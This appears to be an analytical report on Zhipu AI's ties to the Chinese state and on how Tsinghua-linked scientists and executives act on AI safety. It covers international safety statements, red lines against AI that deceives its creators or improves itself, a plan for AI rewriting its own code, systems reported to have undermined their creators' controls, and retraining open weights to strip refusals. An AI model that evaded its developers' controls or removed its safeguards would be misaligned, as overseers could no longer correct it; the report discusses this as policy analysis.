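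Zhipu received most of its government money late. Its early backers included the venture firm HongShan and the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent. Chen's *Zhipu makes AI products using LLMs* describes a change in spring 2025, when Hangzhou led a funding round of 1 billion yuan. Zhuhai then invested 500 million, Chengdu 300 million and Beijing 200 million. Zhipu has subsidiaries in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, so these cities were probably also paying to attract jobs and a well-known company.

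Chen suggests that Zhipu's Tsinghua origins may have helped to attract this money. That is plausible, but state money is now common across Chinese AI. To Vima reports that nearly half of all equity investment in China in the first half of 2026 went into AI, and that most of this money came from government-backed funds. A state shareholder is therefore weak evidence that a lab has a special relationship with the state.

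Direct grants seem to matter much less. Zhipu's "other income", where companies usually record grants, was 19 million yuan in 2024, less than 1% of what it spent on research and development.

### Public customers

Zhipu depends on public bodies more clearly for sales than for investment. Much of its revenue has come from installing models on customers' own computers, which appeals to public bodies with sensitive data. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* found that telecoms companies supplied 13.6% of this revenue in 2025 and other public-sector clients 29.4%. State enterprises dominate China's telecoms industry. ChinaTalk dates the figures to the first nine months of the year, but they may cover only the first six, because the overseas revenue it gives for the same period matches Zhipu's six-month accounts.

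On-premise work made up 84.8% of Zhipu's revenue in that half-year. If all the telecoms customers were state-owned, the public share of total revenue was:

(13.6% + 29.4%) × 84.8% = 36%

Without the telecoms companies, the figure is 25%. Neither calculation includes public bodies that used Zhipu's cloud service, or state-owned banks and manufacturers that Zhipu may have counted under other industries. A reasonable estimate is something over a third. According to ChinaTalk, Zhipu's second-largest customer in 2025 was almost certainly China Telecom's Ningxia branch.

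Ownership and sales to the state may reinforce each other. The Edge Singapore reports that backing from investors, including Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds, helped Zhipu win contracts from state enterprises. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model had set off a wave of interest in AI among city governments, and that Zhipu and its rivals were trying to profit from it. DeepSeek, which has no Tsinghua founder, thus helped create the market in which Zhipu was selling.

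Selling to the government is also risky. Chen compares Zhipu with four older companies, SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu, that grew by selling computer vision for surveillance. They struggled when the government cut its spending, including Megvii, despite its founders' Tsinghua background.

Zhipu's reliance on public customers has probably fallen since then. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that on-premise work accounted for 73.7% of revenue in 2025 as a whole, while cloud revenue nearly quadrupled. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and attributes the growth to a sharp shift towards cloud services. Public bodies also buy these services, but demand from software developers around the world has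 made Zhipu less dependent on large domestic contracts.

### Advisers and officials

Tsinghua professors sit on the government's AI advisory bodies, as WireScreen notes. The clearest example is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who chairs an expert committee on AI governance that the Ministry of Science and Technology set up in 2019. That June the committee published eight principles for responsible AI, and in 2021 it issued a code of ethics covering research, supply and use. One of the principles is "agile governance", the idea that regulators should adjust rules as a technology develops. Xue had promoted this approach in his academic work, so his influence on official policy is visible here. But the principles are not binding law, and they gave no advantage to any company.

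Other well-known professors hold less governmental positions. Andrew Yao runs Tsinghua's College of AI, and Zhang Yaqin, the former Baidu president, leads a university institute that works with industry. Xi Jinping did write to Yao in June 2024 to mark his 20 years of teaching at Tsinghua. Zhang Bo belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, and was also Zhipu's chief scientist when the company listed. None of this shows that any of them shaped a rule to suit Zhipu.

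Academics from universities other than Tsinghua also advise the Party's leaders on AI. The Politburo, the Party's top policy body, held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the 2018 session, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the 2025 session.

Contact between officials and company leaders follows a similar pattern. OpenAI's 2025 report *Chinese Progress at the Front* named Zhipu as a major rival, as CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, has proudly recalled. OpenAI also wrote that Zhipu's leaders often met Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang. That description needs support from other sources, because OpenAI competes with Zhipu and gains if foreign customers see Zhipu as an arm of the state. Company leaders outside Tsinghua's circle also meet senior officials. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek attended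 a meeting with Li in January 2025 and another with Xi Jinping the next month.

Officials also like to share in a success. Beijing's city government republished Beijing Daily's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), which celebrates Zhipu's listing as a milestone that puts the city at the forefront of the global race. Such publicity shows that Zhipu is useful to the city's image, but it is weak evidence about who makes the company's decisions.

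### The American restrictions

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, which means that exporting American technology to them requires a licence. The department said that they had advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It did not publish its evidence for this. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

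Zhipu later told investors that from 2022 to mid-2025 it had not relied on anything covered by American export rules, so the listing had done it no material harm. It expected no such harm in the near future, as long as Washington did not widen the restrictions. One reason may be that Zhipu rents much of its computing power. According to ChinaTalk, its five largest suppliers in 2025 were all Chinese cloud providers, so other companies had to obtain the chips.

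Zhipu still has fewer chips than it wants, despite the lack of material harm. Its researchers told To Vima that they often get a fifth of the high-end chips available to their counterparts at OpenAI and Google. Researchers at Alibaba said the same, so the shortage probably has more to do with America's general controls on chip exports than with Zhipu's place on the Entity List.

In March 2025 the Commerce Department also added BAAI, the institute behind Wu Dao. Neither decision covered Tsinghua itself or all the companies its graduates run. Of the five leading developers that WireScreen studied, only Zhipu was on an American restriction list in February 2025. In June 2026 the Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its separate list of companies it considers linked to China's military. Neither company began as a Tsinghua spin-out.

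Party membership doesn't explain which institutions were restricted. Of the 52 leading figures on The Wire China's roster, 12 worked at restricted institutions and seven were Party members, but only one was in both groups.

### State direction or a talent pool

Zhipu is the best evidence for the view that the network is a channel of state direction. A public university supplied its original research, public bodies now own a sizeable minority of its shares, and state customers provided perhaps a third of its revenue in early 2025. Its work abroad also suits Chinese foreign policy. CGTN says Zhipu leads an alliance to build nationally controlled AI systems with ten South-East Asian countries and ten members of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

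Zhipu's foreign business was still small in the first half of 2025. Overseas sales made up just under 10% of its total revenue, and nearly all of them came from Malaysia and Singapore. CGTN gives the figure as 11.6%, but that is their share of on-premise revenue. Governments that want control over their own AI are also attractive customers, so Zhipu had a commercial reason to pursue them whether or not officials encouraged it.

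The alternative view is that Tsinghua trains many of China's best computer scientists, and the state backs whichever of them succeed. The timing of the city governments' investments in Zhipu supports this. So does DeepSeek, which has no Tsinghua founder but drew a national fund, a meeting with Xi and a wave of interest from city governments. To Vima reports that some officials compared Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find security flaws in software, to a nuclear weapon. Beijing now supports domestic developers through a national fund and easier listing rules, neither of which is reserved for Tsinghua graduates.

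This view fits Zhipu's first years less well. Tsinghua became a shareholder at the founding in 2019, and a company probably linked to BAAI contributed intellectual property in 2021, long before the city funds arrived. The state was therefore involved in Zhipu from the start as the owner of research the founders needed, though that is different from telling them what to build.

WireScreen finds that founders, big technology companies and the state all hold stakes in the leading labs, in different proportions, so the labs can't be classed simply as private or state-owned. This describes ownership well, but it doesn't show who gives the orders. Better evidence would be a case in which officials asked a company, through a Tsinghua connection, to give up profit, change its research or hand over technology, and the company did so because they asked. No such case is on public record. Secret instructions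 would leave few traces, so their absence from the record is only moderate evidence against them.

There is clearer evidence that the state uses its ordinary regulatory powers. Chinese authorities have been pressing AI companies to give up holding companies registered abroad. StepFun dismantled its foreign structure in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering the same step before a Hong Kong listing. Zhipu was already incorporated in China, so it had no need to. Officials could press StepFun and Moonshot without owning a controlling stake in either or going through a professor.

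## What Tsinghua-linked leaders say and do about AI safety

Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin (also written Ya-Qin Zhang) are the Tsinghua academics best known abroad for warning about advanced AI. None of them runs a company that builds large language models, so they risk little by signing a warning. Tang Jie and Zhang Peng of Zhipu have signed some of the same statements while competing to build the kind of AI they warn about. Their signatures therefore need checking against what they argue elsewhere and what their company does.

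### What the academics have signed

In October 2023 Yao and Zhang Yaqin convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Chinese and Western scientists have met four more times since and issued a joint statement each time. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists who signed the first three statements.

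| Statement | Andrew Yao | Zhang Yaqin | Xue Lan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford dialogue, October 2023 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Co-author | Co-author | Co-author |
| Venice dialogue, September 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Shanghai dialogue, July 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | Signed | Signed | Not confirmed |
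| London dialogue, April 2026 | Signed | Signed | Not confirmed |

The scientists' requests became more specific over time. Near Oxford they asked in general terms for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks. In Beijing they proposed red lines against developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund ways of checking developers' safety claims. In Shanghai they cited evidence that existing systems had undermined their creators' controls, and asked for mandatory safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards. All three Tsinghua academics signed the Shanghai statement.

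In London the scientists said they expected that within a year, people with very few resources would have access to some cyberattack methods previously available only to states. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text of their declaration. The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on legally binding capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo testing before release, and its developer might have to delay the release. The university's English announcement, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), names Yao and Zhang Yaqin as signatories but doesn't mention Xue.

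The 25-author *Science* paper, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", has the most detailed proposals. Tsinghua's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) reproduces it with a Chinese translation. The paper estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A third of Zhipu's research and development spending in 2024 would have been about 730 million yuan.

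The paper also proposed rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Developers would have to give outside auditors full access from the start of a model's development. They would also have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. This would put the burden of proof on the company rather than the regulator.

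In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Yaqin among the signatories. Zhang had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence appeal to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

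Xue's position is clear enough despite the missing signatures. On 30 April 2026 he spoke at a US Capitol meeting on existential risks from AI, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Tsinghua University (2026). Xue and Yao also have prominent roles in China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), so they can put their views to officials as well as to the public.

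### An older Tsinghua approach

Tsinghua researchers were working on a narrower kind of safety well before these dialogues. In *Toward the Third Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and their colleague Su Hang divided the field's history into generations. First-generation systems followed rules written by experts. People could understand how these systems reasoned, but nobody could write enough rules to cover the real world. The second generation, deep learning, finds patterns in large amounts of data, which makes it more capable but also opaque and easy to fool. Zhang and his co-authors wanted a third generation that would combine human knowledge with data, algorithms and computing power, and be explainable and robust.

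Zhu's group had shown how easily deep learning could fail. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2018), Zhu and his co-authors altered a photograph of the Alps so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and an image classifier labelled it a dog with 99.99% confidence. Their method works out how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, makes a tiny change and repeats. Each step also carries over the direction of earlier steps, which is the "momentum" in the title. This stops the attack from exploiting the quirks of one classifier, so others that the attacker has never examined often misclassify the altered picture too. The method won both attack contests at a leading machine-learning conference in 2017.

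Zhu's group extended this research to chatbots. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), the group found that altered images made Bard give wrong descriptions 22% of the time. Tian Tian, a former doctoral student of Zhu's, runs RealAI, a Beijing company that grew out of the research and sells AI security products. He signed the Beijing red lines in 2024.

Yao and his co-signatories worry about more than robustness. A robust model does what its developers intended even when somebody tries to trick it. But it could still give dangerous help to a user its developers did not anticipate, or pursue a goal they specified badly.

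### What the company heads say

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024 and the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight leading developers, and Zhang is the only one of their leaders who signed the 2025 call. Fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed it, but nobody at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Meta or xAI did.

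Zhang may not have expected the ban to affect Zhipu soon. Three weeks before the call came out, he said superintelligence was too vague to tie to a timeline, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025). He thought AI might surpass people in one or several respects by 2030 but would probably still fall far short in many others.

Tang Jie signed the Venice statement in 2024. In September 2025 he signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Its *Individual Signatories* list identifies him as Zhipu's founder. The organisers' press release names Yao as another supporter.

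Tang's July 2026 letter to his staff is more ambitious in tone. 每日经济新闻's *智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光* (2026) describes a two-year plan with four goals, the last of which is safety. Tang wrote that safety constraints must become firmer as capabilities grow. He promised on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its answers. That would be several times Zhipu's entire research and development spending in 2024, and would easily meet the recommendation in the *Science* paper. But the letter is not binding, and only Zhipu's later spending can show whether Tang meant it.

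Another of the four goals is hard to reconcile with the Beijing red lines. Tang wants AI systems to learn by competing against each other and to rewrite their own code inside a secure sandbox, so that human engineers no longer limit the pace of progress. Zhang Peng had signed a statement opposing AI that improves itself autonomously. Zhipu could respect that red line by having a person approve every change, but human engineers would then limit the pace again.

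Tang is also openly competitive. When Elon Musk predicted in June that China would not match Anthropic's Fable model until early 2027, Tang replied on X, "Won't take that long," according to To Vima.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Liu Zhiyuan of ModelBest and Zhu Jun of Shengshu signed none of the first three dialogue statements. The meetings were small, so the three men may not have attended. Zhu's technical views have been in print since at least 2018, and Moonshot's handling of its latest model is better evidence of Yang's priorities than his missing signature.

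### Tang's case for openness

In the same July letter, Tang argued that the most advanced AI should stay broadly accessible rather than belong to a select few. According to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026), he thinks real security comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Zhipu had acted on this view by releasing GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model that allows commercial use.

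There is a reasonable case for Tang's view, since outside researchers can study an open-weight model in far more depth than one they can reach only through a company's website, and a hospital or bank can run it without sending data to anyone else. Sina News' *美国AI业界人士：中国开放模型更有利于维护AI安全* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that a growing number of people in the American industry consider Chinese open-weight models better for safety than closed ones. Anthropic takes the opposite view. Zhipu and Anthropic both have a commercial interest here, since open releases win Zhipu users and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

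Developers cannot recall model weights once they publish them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep copies indefinitely and retrain them to remove the model's refusals. If a researcher then finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can fix the next version but not the copies already in circulation. The London signatories called open-weight releases "irreversible" and described the safeguards on such models as "fragile and routinely bypassed". They wanted testing before release and, where necessary, a delay so that defenders could repair vulnerable systems, but they did not ask for a ban on open weights.

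Tang's argument works best for faults that everyone wants to fix, such as wrong medical advice. It is much weaker when the danger is a capability that some users want for harmful purposes, because openness gives it to them too. This hardly matters for most models, but the London signatories' position is stronger for a model that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. Tang would need to explain how defenders could act before attackers did.

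The Chinese government has not settled the matter either. According to Popa, Reuters reported shortly before Tang's letter that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced open models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) says that policy analysts had also begun to expect regulation to change as models like GLM-5.2 caught up with the best in the world.

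On 17 July, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in a speech in Shanghai, which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), points out that Xi's next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable. China's rules on generative AI likewise give development and security equal weight, and Webster concludes that the government has yet to decide how to balance them. Open-weight releases have continued. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

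### What the companies do

Zhipu made its most concrete safety promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories; MiniMax joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to explain what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

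Zhipu missed the deadline for publishing a frontier AI safety policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, identified 12 companies with published policies, and neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was among them.

China's AI industry has made its own, less demanding commitments. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, promised measures such as setting up safety teams and testing their models for serious risks. In July 2025, a government research institute, Tsinghua and other bodies issued an expanded version that added international cooperation and the prevention of risks from the most advanced AI. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that the institute planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing, which would be more informative than the signatures if the results become public.

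The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and DeepSeek a D each in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The highest grade, a C+, went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute also organised the superintelligence call and counts support for it as an indicator in the index, so Zhang Peng's signature may have helped Zhipu's grade. The index did not cover Moonshot or MiniMax.

Two releases from 2026 give a more direct comparison. Zhipu announced that its GLM-5.3 model had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, To Vima reports. Moonshot, by contrast, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement:

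(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) = 16.5%

The filtering probably had a modest effect, because hacking depends heavily on general programming and reasoning, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model on the missing material. But filtering is one of the few precautions that remain in place when a developer publishes a model. The London signatories recommended it for dangerous biological knowledge, to slow the spread of such capabilities until better safeguards exist.

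Zhipu presented hacking ability as a selling point, whereas Moonshot accepted a lower score to limit misuse. Zhipu's announcement does not prove that the company was careless, because defenders need the same skills to find and repair flaws.

Anthropic has accused both companies of large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. Neither has commented, according to To Vima. The accusation comes from a competitor and is mainly about breaking Anthropic's terms of use. It also matters for safety, because distillation can copy a model's skills without the monitoring applied to the original.

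### Whether a Tsinghua tie predicts a safety position

Zhipu and Moonshot have the closest personal connection of any two companies in the network, since Tang once taught Yang. Yet Zhipu's leaders have signed more safety statements, while Moonshot made a greater sacrifice to take a precaution with a model. Tang signed the early dialogue statements, but Liu Zhiyuan and Zhu Jun, who are also serving professors, did not. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, is outside Tsinghua's circle but also signed the Beijing red lines.

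DeepSeek has no Tsinghua founder, but its record is almost the same as Zhipu's. It publishes its weights, signed the same Chinese commitments and received the same grade. MiniMax, whose founder Yan Junjie was only briefly at Tsinghua, joined the Seoul commitments after Zhipu and was also missing from METR's list of companies with published policies. Yan also favours openness. The day before Tang's letter, he promised shares equal to 1% of MiniMax to support open-source developers, 每日经济新闻 reports.

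This evidence suggests that a Tsinghua tie is a poor predictor of a company's safety policy, although the sample is very small. The companies' shared position as challengers better explains their support for open weights, because free models help them win users from richer American rivals. The one visible difference is that Zhipu's leaders take part in international safety discussions far more than the heads of the other start-ups. Colleagues like Yao, who helped to start the dialogues, may be part of the reason.

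It is harder to show that academic advisers have changed a company's decision. The scientists met Chinese chief executives after agreeing on the Beijing red lines, and presented the Shanghai statement to senior executives at technology companies. The organisers' accounts of these meetings mention enthusiastic officials but no promises from companies. At Zhipu, academic influence is hard to separate from the company's own decisions because Tang is both a professor and the chief scientist.

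Moonshot's filtering came six months after Yao and Zhang Yaqin recommended a similar technique in London. But they proposed it for biology, and the idea was already well known. Moonshot could just as easily have been responding to officials alarmed by AI's hacking abilities.
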